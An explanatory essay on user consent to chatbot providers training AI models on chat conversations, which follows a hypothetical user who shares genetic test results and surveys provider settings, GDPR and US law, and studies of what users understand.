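# User consent and the use of chat conversations as AI training data

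## How a conversation becomes training data, and what consent would have to achieve

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by computing with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on very large collections of text. Most of this text comes from the public web, but some comes from the chatbots' own users. Providers, the companies that run these services, keep what people type and upload together with the model's replies, and train later models on part of it. Most consumer services use an opt-out scheme, in which a user's conversations are available for training unless the user takes a step to stop it. Under a stricter opt-in scheme, the provider may train on them only if the user actively allows it. The two schemes differ in their default, the setting that applies to someone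 who does nothing.

Providers present the setting as a choice that leaves users in control. Critics doubt that users who may never notice making this choice have consented, and some doubt that consent is the right test.

An ordinary case illustrates the dispute. Joan has learned from her doctor that she carries a harmful variant of the gene BRCA2, which raises the risk of breast, ovarian and prostate cancer. That evening she pastes two paragraphs of the clinic's letter into a chatbot and asks what they mean. She adds that her brother, Denis Hartley, had prostate cancer at 51, and asks whether he should be tested too. The chatbot gives a clear and useful answer. When Joan opened her account a year ago, the sign-up screen included a line about using conversations to improve the service, with a link to the settings. She pressed the button to continue and has not looked at the settings since.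 The training setting was on when she signed up and still is.

### From chat to model

The provider first stores the conversation, whatever the training setting, because it needs the text to answer Joan's follow-up questions and to check for abuse. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives similar reasons for briefly keeping chats even when users have turned the setting off. Training is a further use of this stored text. Joan plainly accepted the storage, since she could not have had her answer without it, and the dispute is about the training.

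Next the provider selects conversations and cleans them, which includes de-identification, the removal of names, contact details and other identifiers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes cutting the link between a chat and the user's ID, then running tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also reports steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. In Joan's case, a filter might delete "Denis Hartley" but keep the description of a woman with a BRCA2 variant whose brother had prostate cancer at 51.

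People then review some of the conversations. Google sends a subset to trained reviewers, some at outside firms, and disconnects the chats from users' accounts before those firms get them. The reviewers judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI also sends selected portions of users' content to contractors for annotation. Users also rate replies themselves. If Joan's chatbot were ChatGPT and she pressed the thumbs-up button, OpenAI could train on the entire conversation, including the clinic letter, even if she had opted out of training.

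The text can now enter training at either of two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model goes through an enormous body of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next at each point. Training adjusts the weights slightly so that the text that actually came next gets a higher probability. If Joan's conversation were in that body of text, training would push the model to predict her sentences about herself and Denis.

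Post-training comes afterwards and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers can use a conversation here in more than one way. They can take a good reply, whether the model's own or a reviewer's rewrite, and train the model to give it in answer to Joan's question. Usually only the reply then serves as the target, with the question as context. They can also work from preferences. A reviewer or a user sees two replies, A and B, and marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers fit a separate model that gives each reply a score *r*, chosen so that

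P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88 percent chance. Developers then train the chatbot towards replies that score highly, so a judgment about one answer to one worried sister can shape replies to people in quite different situations. How a conversation is used in training probably matters for privacy too. Models can retain some training examples almost word for word (memorization), and Joan's own words are at greater risk of this when they are the text the model is trained to produce.

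Finally, the provider releases the new model. Everyone who uses it gets output from weights that Joan's conversation very slightly influenced.

Developers train on conversations partly because other text is scarce. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who have already scraped most of the English-language web, now pay for licensed material, and have a strong incentive to collect more from their own customers. Conversations also contain information the web lacks. A medical website shows how an expert explains BRCA2, but not which words a frightened layperson uses or which part of the explanation she didn't follow and asked about again. OpenAI says that training on real problems makes its models more accurate and helps it better understand what users need and prefer. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025)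 adds that chats improve safety by helping the company build detectors of harmful content that flag fewer harmless conversations. The company also expects gains in coding, analysis and reasoning. These benefits are real, and some go to people like Joan, but they do not settle whether the provider may use her letter.

### What consent does

Consent can make conduct legitimate that would otherwise be wrong, and sometimes illegal. For example, a homeowner's permission makes a visitor a guest rather than a trespasser. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power "moral magic", and *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) applies the phrase to privacy law.

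Consent is therefore needed only where the conduct would otherwise wrong somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* makes it a condition of legitimacy for interventions in a person's body or private sphere, at least when these are substantial. A defender of current practice could say that training on one chat among many millions, separated from its author's account, is too trivial to need consent. That is plausible for a request to shorten a cover letter but much harder to accept for a clinic letter that a contractor may read, so there is reason to ask what valid consent from Joan would involve. Valid consent has five conditions.

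- Consent is *informed* if the person has the facts that matter to the decision: that the provider trains on conversations, that people may read them, what the provider removes first. Some of the facts are hard for anyone to supply. As *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) points out, even the developers of many such systems do not fully understand what training on user data means for privacy.
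- It is *understood* if she has taken those facts in as they bear on her. The line on the sign-up screen made a fact available to Joan. Whether she grasped that "conversations" would one day include her clinic's letter is another matter.
- It is *free* if nobody has coerced or manipulated her and she can refuse at a reasonable cost. A chatbot that works just as well with training switched off does well on this condition, and a switch buried four menus deep does badly.
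- It is *specific* if it covers a definite use. Training fits this awkwardly, since a model has no single purpose. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that people who agree to AI training are in effect authorizing systems that may later narrow their options, through predictions about them or synthetic portraits of them. That worry applies most directly to systems that profile individuals, which Anthropic says it does not do with its training data. The more general point survives: a person who agrees to "improving our models" has agreed to a use whose outer limits nobody has drawn.
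- It is *revocable* if she can take it back and the withdrawal has an effect. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, even repeated past consent does not license an intervention once the person has changed her mind. Weights that already reflect a conversation are the obvious difficulty.

Few everyday agreements fully meet all five requirements. Medical ethicists have argued for decades over how strictly to interpret them, especially the requirement of understanding.

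### Authorization or fair dealing

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) gives the standard account. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a patient or research subject gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Authorization is what separates consent from assent. They argue that a patient who just goes along with the doctor's orders has submitted, much as a child submits to punishment by the school principal, and has not given permission for anything. A person who authorizes an act uses her own authority to give someone else the right to do it, and takes on some responsibility for what that person then does. She must understand that she is doing this and intend to do it. The authorization may be narrow or broad, so a user could in principle hand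 over all her future conversations, provided she knew that she was doing so.

Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Their example is a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not. Conversely, a person can authorize something autonomously without giving legally valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a well-informed nineteen-year-old who decides, after long thought, to give her twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Solove notes that the American approach to online privacy counts people as consenting if they keep using a service or fail to opt out. This is consent in the institutional sense, and it may or may not match what the user meant to permit.

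On the authorization account, Joan clearly did not authorize the training, though rules may well treat her as having consented. She pressed a button to sign up, with no thought of giving anyone the right to train on her medical history. This would be true even if the risk to her were tiny, because risk is not part of the definition. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and reject the suggestion that it already covers bank withdrawals and appliance repairs. But they allow that it could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorization, and applying it to chats relies on that extension.

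Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, think the standard authorization account of consent asks too much. They point to the therapeutic misconception, the tendency of people in clinical trials to believe that doctors are choosing treatments for their individual benefit when the protocol has fixed the treatments in advance. Strictly applied, the authorization account would invalidate the consent of everyone who believes this, and so undermine a good deal of accepted research. Hardly anyone draws that conclusion, and Miller and Wertheimer take this as a sign that the account is wrong.

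PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer by the research-ethics association's director, describes two cases central to Miller and Wertheimer's argument. In the first, a trial compares two standard treatments for depression with similar risks and benefits. The investigators explain clearly that each subject's treatment will be chosen by chance, but some subjects still believe that the doctor will choose. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to turn these people away, because they had adequate information, wanted to take part, and stand to lose nothing by it. In the second, a trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. Subjects who make the same mistake in this trial miss a serious possible disadvantage, so their consent is not valid. Valid consent therefore requires more understanding when the stakes are higher. When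 they are low, an honest effort to explain in plain language can be enough. The person asking for consent also has interests, including fair notice of when he may rely on a yes.

Joan's mistake resembles the therapeutic misconception. She thought the exchange was wholly for her benefit, when it also served a project of the provider's. On the fair-transaction account, her consent may still be valid despite this mistake, whereas on the authorization account it is not. If the line on the sign-up screen was plain, the switch easy to find, the risk small and the use one she would not have minded, the provider may have treated her fairly and may rely on her click.

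It is also fragile because it depends on the risk, and Joan's risk differs from that of someone asking for a recipe. A single setting covers both, so the fair-transaction account might approve the setting for most of a person's chats and reject it for the one about her genes. Sorting chats into harmless and sensitive would not be simple either. Jennifer King, in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), gives the example of a request for heart-friendly dinners, from which a company could infer that the user's health is poor.

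Two objections to Miller and Wertheimer also have some force for chatbots. PRIM&R's director accepts that consent procedures can be lighter where risks are lower, but not that low risk excuses leaving people unaware that they are research subjects. A chatbot user who does not know that her conversations are training data is in a similar position. She is missing more than the details, and Miller and Wertheimer's depression patients do not show that this is harmless, because they had at least decided to join a trial. Jansen's *Two Models of Informed Consent* (2022) considers what the person seeking consent knows. Suppose a willing participant has had every fair opportunity to learn about a trial and has declined to learn. If it is still wrong for a researcher who knows this to enrol her, the authorization account explains why, but the wrong is hard to explain on the fair-transaction account.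 Providers can see how many of their users have ever opened the settings page. A provider that has good reason to think most users are unaware of the training setting is in the position of Jansen's researcher.

The authorization account has its own difficulty at this scale, since no provider can interview hundreds of millions of people to check what they have understood. Faden and Beauchamp accept that rules for institutions must take account of cost and of what it is reasonable to ask of professionals, and they leave open whether minimal-risk activities need consent rules at all. But they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from real authorization. To compare imperfect rules, they propose that, other things being equal, one set is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and lets fewer non-autonomous ones pass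 as consent.

This test is useful for comparing opt-in with opt-out. An opt-out scheme does badly on the last count whenever users fail to notice the setting, because their silence is treated as permission. Opt-in removes much of that error, though people can press "allow" as thoughtlessly as "continue". But opt-in could produce fewer genuine authorizations if users who would knowingly have left the setting on never get around to switching it on. How much better opt-in is overall therefore depends partly on how many users notice the setting and how many get around to changing it.

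### Agreement and protection

Whether Joan agreed and whether Joan is safe are separate questions. She might read and understand all the terms, gladly switch the setting on, and later find that a stranger has got a passage of her letter out of the model. The provider may have done her no wrong by training on the letter, but she has still been harmed. On Faden and Beauchamp's analysis, her agreement could even leave her worse placed to complain, since someone who authorizes an act shares responsibility for its consequences, provided the other party carries it out without negligence. Conversely, the provider might train on her chats without valid permission but filter them so thoroughly that nothing about her could come out. She would be safe but could still object that nobody asked her.

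Users' consent is therefore not evidence that filters work, and good filters do not make up for missing consent. The fair-transaction account does connect the two in one way, because better protection lowers the risk, and the lower the risk, the less the provider must do to ensure that users understand what they are agreeing to. This does not help Denis Hartley, who has never dealt with the provider and has had no setting to change. His privacy depends entirely on what his sister typed, what the provider removed and what the model retains.

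## What providers' terms and settings offer, and what the law requires

Joan never changed the training setting, so what her provider may do with the letter depends on its terms and the default it chose. King and colleagues compared such terms across six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), which by some estimates serve nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the notices shown to users, which gave them 28 documents in all. They coded the documents by hand, using categories taken mostly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each coding.

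They concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. They inferred this for Amazon, which their summary table lists as "Not Specified". Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the interface of Nova, Amazon's chatbot. It told users that the company might review and keep their interactions to improve its services, including AI models. Anthropic still had an opt-in scheme in May 2025, but the researchers counted it because the company announced a change that August, before the paper appeared.

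Policies show only what a company reserves the right to do. They often use the word "may", and King and colleagues assume that a company that may train on chats does so unless it expressly says it does not. This assumption could overstate how much training occurs, but that matters less for consent, because a user who accepts a broad permission accepts all of it, including uses the company has not yet made.

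The six differed more on how long they kept chats. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI reserved the right to keep at least some of them indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to three or 36 months, but it kept chats for three years if human reviewers had read them. The companies also had different policies on children. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not check ages. Microsoft accepted teenagers and promised not to train on their chats, while Google trained on them only if the teenager opted in. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from 13 and described no separate treatment for them, so King and colleagues think they probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, though children cannot legally consent to it. OpenAI has since let parents manage the training setting if they link their account to their teenager's.

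Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on material from its business products unless the organization opts in. If Joan's clinic drafted its letter with a business version of ChatGPT, the letter became available for training only when Joan pasted it into her personal account.

A user would have had to read a lot to learn all this. King and colleagues needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and at nearly every company they found that help pages and secondary notices described practices the main policy left out. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to secondary policies.

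### The settings in late 2026

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, February 2026) makes a similar comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, also worked from public documents and screens and did not audit the companies' internal practices. For each service, the study covers what happens by default, how a user can stop it, and what the user gives up by stopping it. The table shows the results, with the ChatGPT and Claude entries updated from the companies' help pages.

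| Service | Training on personal accounts | How to stop it | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or file a request in the privacy portal | Nothing; chat history stays |
| Gemini | Generally on while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | New chats are no longer saved beyond short-term storage; outside the European Economic Area and the UK, personalization goes too |
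| Claude | On unless the user turns it off, at sign-up or later | Turn off the model improvement setting | No stated loss of features |
| Grok | On by default | Separate settings on X and on grok.com | No loss of access |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits it; default unclear | Policy mentions an opt-out but no clear path | Not disclosed |

Some services still train only with users' permission, according to Axios' August 2026 overview, *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. King and colleagues point to Apple as a large company that does not train on user data. But the largest providers have moved toward training by default. Google announced in the summer of 2026 that it would train on photos and other material that people upload through its search engine unless they opt out.

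Consent is valid only if it is free, so it matters what users lose by refusing. In ChatGPT, the switch that stopped training once also turned off chat history, and users who wanted to keep their history without allowing training had to find a separate request form. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* describes how the company later separated the two settings. Gemini still links them. If Joan wanted to come back to her BRCA2 conversation after Denis had seen his own doctor, she would have to leave "Keep Activity" on, which also allows Google to use the chat to improve its models. Christakis regards this as a serious pressure on the user's choice and recommends that providers offer full history with training off.

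The switches also cover less than their names suggest. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice mode has its own control, and Codex, the company's coding agent, has another for the extra context in a user's coding environments, which the main switch does not affect. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only in that browser. OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programs, which open up more sensitive capabilities such as cybersecurity work, even when the switch is off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its automated safety systems to train the models that detect abuse, whatever the user has chosen.

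The switches also differ on older conversations. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, while Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* to stop using previously stored chats in future training runs as well. Neither switch affects models the companies have already trained.

As with ChatGPT, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down can undo an opt-out on other services. Christakis found the same rule at Grok, where the warning appeared on a help page but not beside the setting. Google promises not to train on chats when "Keep Activity" is off, but only if the user submits no feedback. Anthropic, in *Is my data used for model training?*, reserves the right to train on conversations that users have rated, and mentions no exception for people who have switched training off. A company cannot learn much from a rating without seeing what the user rated, which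 is a fair reason to collect the conversation but a weaker reason to train on the parts the user did not rate.

Anthropic also ties the training choice to storage. In 2025, it announced that it would still keep chats for 30 days if users declined training and for up to five years if they allowed it. The current version of *How long do you store my data?* applies the five years to de-identified data in training pipelines, and gives 30 days as the time it takes to clear a deleted chat from back-end storage. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training. Anthropic keeps conversations attached to feedback for five years and those flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two. Someone who agrees to "help improve" a model may also be agreeing, perhaps without noticing, to have their words kept about sixty times as long.

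Anthropic's change is also hard to classify. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had to make a choice by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, while new users choose during sign-up. ChatGPT requires less of its users, and Christakis calls Anthropic's opt-out path one of the more visible ones. But the switch was on by default, so anyone who accepted the terms without changing it allowed training. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, recorded the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in Wheeler (2025), *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. That is correct under the definitions used here, because leaving the switch alone counted as agreeing.

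### When users cannot tell what they have chosen

Some users doubt that their training opt-outs stay in place. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes a September 2026 discussion on the forum Hacker News in which people reported switching off ChatGPT's training setting and later finding it on again, some after an app update or a change of plan. Others, several of them in the EU, wrote that theirs had stayed off for months or years. OpenAI replied that it respects opt-outs but did not explain the reports. These are anecdotes, and people do misremember which settings they have changed. A fault that loses the setting when an account changes could also explain the reports, and nothing in the discussion shows that OpenAI reset anyone's choice on purpose.

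The same week, a developer argued publicly that offering both a switch and a privacy-portal request made it seem that one alone might not be enough. An OpenAI employee called this "flatly false", and according to the company's documentation, either one is enough. Setting names also change. Christakis recorded Claude's setting as "Help Improve Claude" in February 2026, and it now appears in Anthropic's instructions as "Help Improve our AI models".

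Users also cannot easily learn whether a particular conversation was used. The mathematician Andreas Thom had discussed his work with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced a result in his specialty. OpenAI acknowledged that the result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and a colleague. Thom asked the company whether his conversations had been in the training data. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a story in The Verge, Thom complained that the reply addressed only direct access to his chats. OpenAI had stated that its researchers and agents did not see other mathematicians' unpublished work, but that it could not fully rule out that de-identified usage data had helped to improve its models. Thom objected that removing a name from the data does not remove the idea.

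### Consent in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids a company to use personal data without one of six legal bases. One of these is consent, which the regulation defines much as ethicists do. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and must make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it.

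The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in the Planet49 case in 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place advertising cookies on the player's device, and players had to untick it to refuse. The Court held that this was not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether someone who leaves a ticked box alone agreed to it or never read it. The Court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as agreeing to the cookies, because consent has to be specific to the use in question.

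Joan's case is similar. She pressed a button to open an account, and the training switch was already on. Under Planet49, neither pressing the button nor leaving the switch on counts as consent to training on her conversations. Anthropic's pop-up is a harder case because it asked users directly and required a response. But a switch already set to "on" is difficult to distinguish from a pre-ticked box, and someone who pressed "accept" to get back to work may have given the switch no more thought than Planet49's players gave the cookies.

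### Training without consent

Providers that operate in Europe mostly do not rely on consent. All the companies in King and colleagues' sample that referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interests as their legal basis instead. This basis allows a company to use personal data without permission if it passes three tests. The company must have a real and lawful interest, such as improving its product. The use must be necessary, meaning that the company could not reasonably achieve the same thing less intrusively. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

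People then have a right to object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. The training switch offers more, since Joan could use it without giving a reason, but legally it belongs with the right to object. When a user leaves the switch alone, European law lets the company use her data without treating her as having agreed, provided that the company has passed the three tests, has told her what it is doing, and lets her refuse.

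A company must inform users whichever legal basis it chooses for using their data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI, for example, could not leave it to its contractors to tell users that contractors read their chats.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered how these rules apply to AI in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training a model on personal data, but only after a case-by-case assessment. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the context in which it collected the data, and the possible later uses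 of the model. The Board added that publishing the legally required information does not by itself make a use expected. It also listed measures that can tip the balance in the company's favour, including removing identifiers, leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start.

The Board expressly left out sensitive data, the category that matters most to Joan. The GDPR prohibits the use of health and genetic data outside a short list of exceptions, which includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. Taken literally, a provider that trains on the clinic's letter needs Joan's explicit consent or another exception, and a default setting supplies neither. Information about her brother's cancer is health data too, and he has not consented to its use. Providers can answer that they do not seek such data and try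 to filter it out, but the strength of that answer depends on how well the filters work.

The courts have been more accommodating so far, though in a case about public posts rather than chat conversations. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. On the court's preliminary assessment, Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, had taken steps to reduce the intrusion, and had given users ways to keep their posts out. The judges also declined to find that the ban on sensitive data barred the training merely because some posts would contain such data. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had let the project go ahead after the company agreed to clearer notices, an easier objection form and a longer notice period.

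Meta's users had posted publicly, whereas Joan typed her messages into a private chat to get advice. The argument about users' reasonable expectations that helped Meta is therefore weaker for a chatbot provider. The ruling also came in urgent proceedings and concerned public posts, so it does not settle the question for private conversations.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, in part for training on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for not being open enough with users. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

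The European Commission wants to write the permissive reading into the law. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also add a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the company's efforts to keep it out. Until the European Parliament and the Council adopt those changes, the present text applies. For Joan, the proposal would strengthen the right to opt out and weaken the argument that her provider needed to ask first.

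### Notice and choice in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The usual approach, known as notice and choice, requires a company to publish what it does with data and leaves people to decide whether to use the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A provider is in a fairly strong legal position if it discloses that it trains on chats, but it can face FTC action for deception if it trains on them after promising not to.

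In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then revised its policy to allow sharing, including of information it already held. In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in nonbinding guidance. They warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on people's data, particularly if it did so retroactively. Anthropic avoided the obvious dangers when it changed its terms in 2025. It notified users directly and did not apply the new terms to old chats unless users resumed them.

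The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. King and colleagues count three cases in which it did so because a company had misused personal information to build an AI system, none of them against a large chatbot developer.

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents more specific rights to find out what a company holds about them, correct or delete it, and stop the company from selling or sharing it. These rights do not let customers stop a company from training its own models on their chats. The Act also lets residents limit the use of sensitive information, including health and genetic data, but only when the company uses it to infer things about them. A provider could argue that training a general model does not do that.

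California's limits on the use of personal information and its definition of consent are less familiar but may matter more. A company may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another compatible purpose that it has disclosed. Under the state's regulations, this depends partly on what consumers reasonably expect. A use that fails this test requires consent. The Act's definition of consent excludes acceptance of broad terms of use and agreement obtained through manipulative design, so Joan's sign-up click would not count in California either. It is less clear whether her provider needed her consent at all, since it can argue that improving a chatbot is compatible with running one.

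Another state law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. King and colleagues expect it to have little effect because the summaries can be very general and the law is hard to enforce.

### The case for opt-out

Regulators who accept opt-out schemes have a better argument than convenience. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to show that the training is necessary, weigh it against users' interests and defend its reasoning to a regulator, whereas one that relies on consent can point to the click, however poorly the person understood it. In principle, relying on legitimate interests puts the work on the party that knows what the data is for. It also protects people who would agree to any request.

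Providers also say they need a broad range of conversations. Microsoft tells users that training on more diverse conversations will help its models handle regional languages and cultural references. An opt-in scheme would include only volunteers, who may differ from other users in language, age and what they ask about. This is a reasonable concern, but no provider in King and colleagues' study published evidence of how much worse a model trained only on volunteers' conversations would be. Without that evidence, it is hard to judge whether training on everyone's conversations by default is necessary in the sense the GDPR requires.

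King and colleagues would require opt-in for everyone. The treatment of business customers supports their case, since providers already train on organizations' data only if they opt in, and still sell them good models. A provider could reply that companies pay more and have confidentiality duties of their own, and that it can leave their data alone only because it has consumers' data to learn from. That may be true, but it would mean that the burden of improving the models falls on people without lawyers to read the terms.

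Christakis takes a middle position. The study found structural opacity rather than abuse, and most of its recommendations would keep the current default. They would separate training from chat history and retention, prevent a click on a feedback button from overriding an opt-out, and make the switch state plainly which uses it stops. These changes would make opting out easier and more reliable for people who look for the switch, but they would do little for Joan, who has not looked. The European balancing test and the Californian rules both consider what a user in her position would expect, so a provider that defends its default on that ground needs to find out whether its users know about the training.

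## Whether users understand what they are agreeing to

Joan accepted her provider's terms without opening them, and research from long before ChatGPT suggests that nearly everybody does the same. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take to read the policies instead. They measured those of 75 of the most popular websites and found that a typical one ran to about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading. Americans visited so many sites that reading each policy once a year would have taken the average user 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours for the same estimate.) Even when skimming, volunteers typically needed about six minutes to find a company's street address in its policy.

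Someone who uses only one chatbot has far less to read, even if that includes all six documents that King and colleagues consulted for OpenAI. But lack of time is only part of the explanation. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About three quarters accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service appeared on everyone's screen. One clause required members to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another covered sharing their data with employers and the National Security Agency. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 percent accepted the terms. For *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the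 exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, and 83 percent accepted terms that asked for a kidney or other "redundant organ".

These participants were filling in a survey about an unfamiliar site, so they had little reason to read carefully, and some may have assumed that no court would enforce such terms. But real customers do not seem to read more. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of over 48,000 people using software companies' sites, in which fewer than 0.2 percent visited the terms of service.

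People who don't read the terms may still know about training from news stories, friends or settings menus, so researchers have to ask them about it directly.

### What chatbot users believe

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers left privacy out of the recruitment notice to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. They showed participants mock settings screens for an invented chatbot, modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. They asked what the training switch, the button to delete all chats and the button to delete the account would each do.

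Asked about the opt-out switch, 54 percent of respondents correctly answered that the provider would stop training on their data but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36 percent thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10 percent thought that the provider would keep training on their data regardless. With only three answers to choose from, some of the 54 percent presumably guessed.

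More people were wrong about deletion. Forty-three percent expected that deleting their chats would clear what the model had learned from them, either at once or within days, and 46 percent expected the same from deleting their account. Malki and colleagues knew of no company that had put this into practice widely for large language models. This mistake affects consent because users who think they can clear the model later will see less risk in leaving the training setting on now.

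Malki and colleagues also described ten situations and asked participants whether each was possible and whether they had come across it before the survey. The table gives the four most relevant to training.

| Situation | Thought it possible | Had come across it before |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains its models on a user's chats | 99.1% | 75.8% |
| Information stays in the model after the original has gone | 98.1% | 51.7% |
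| The company's staff read a user's chats | 91.0% | 39.8% |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's chats | 68.2% | 26.5% |

The first row is the best evidence that users understand what they are agreeing to. But only 28.9 percent of participants had known that they could opt out (7.1 percent had done so), and Malki and colleagues doubt that the 75.8 percent had much more in mind than a company using data to improve its app. Some people in their pilot did not know what training a model meant, so the final survey began with a definition. The second row is hard to reconcile with the answers about deletion. Almost everyone accepted that information could remain after deletion, yet more than two in five expected a delete button to remove it from the model. People may well accept a general statement about AI without applying it to a specific delete button.

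Users in general probably know less than these participants, about 70 percent of whom had a degree. Participants whose education ended at high school had about one-fifth the odds of having heard that companies train on chats, compared with degree holders.

In *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the summer of 2023, 18 of them ChatGPT users, and asked them to draw what happened to their messages. Eight drew something like a search engine, which looked up keywords and combined the results. Four had little idea how the process worked and treated it as a black box or, in one case, as magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that produced an answer word by word.

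Eight participants thought that training used their messages mainly as a sign of whether an answer had been good. This is partly right, but the messages themselves can also become training data. One of the eight could not see how a zip code she had typed could affect the answers anyone got later.

Another ten understood that their own words could shape future replies. Two of these thought that training improved only their own chatbot. One had noticed the answers getting better over the course of a conversation. The other did not want to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled the training. Two people out of 19 are too few to show how common this belief is, but it is easy to form because a chatbot does adapt to what the user has said earlier in a conversation. A user who holds this belief thinks she is agreeing to tune a private assistant, when she is contributing to a product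 that millions of strangers use.

Fourteen of the 19 participants had not known about the opt-out. When Zhang and colleagues described it, six expected it to work for one conversation at a time, like a browser's private mode. If users commonly assume this, some will look for the opt-out only when they have something sensitive to type, and will not realise that training has been on for their other conversations.

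Three years later, some users were still confused about whose chatbot they were training. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant imagined trying a new chatbot for a difficult personal conversation, read one-sentence descriptions of four of nine privacy or security controls, and rated how each would affect their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel. The training opt-out ranked last for protection, with odds of a high rating about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. It ranked second to last for willingness, ahead only of an option to run the AI on the user's own device, which many participants also misunderstood.

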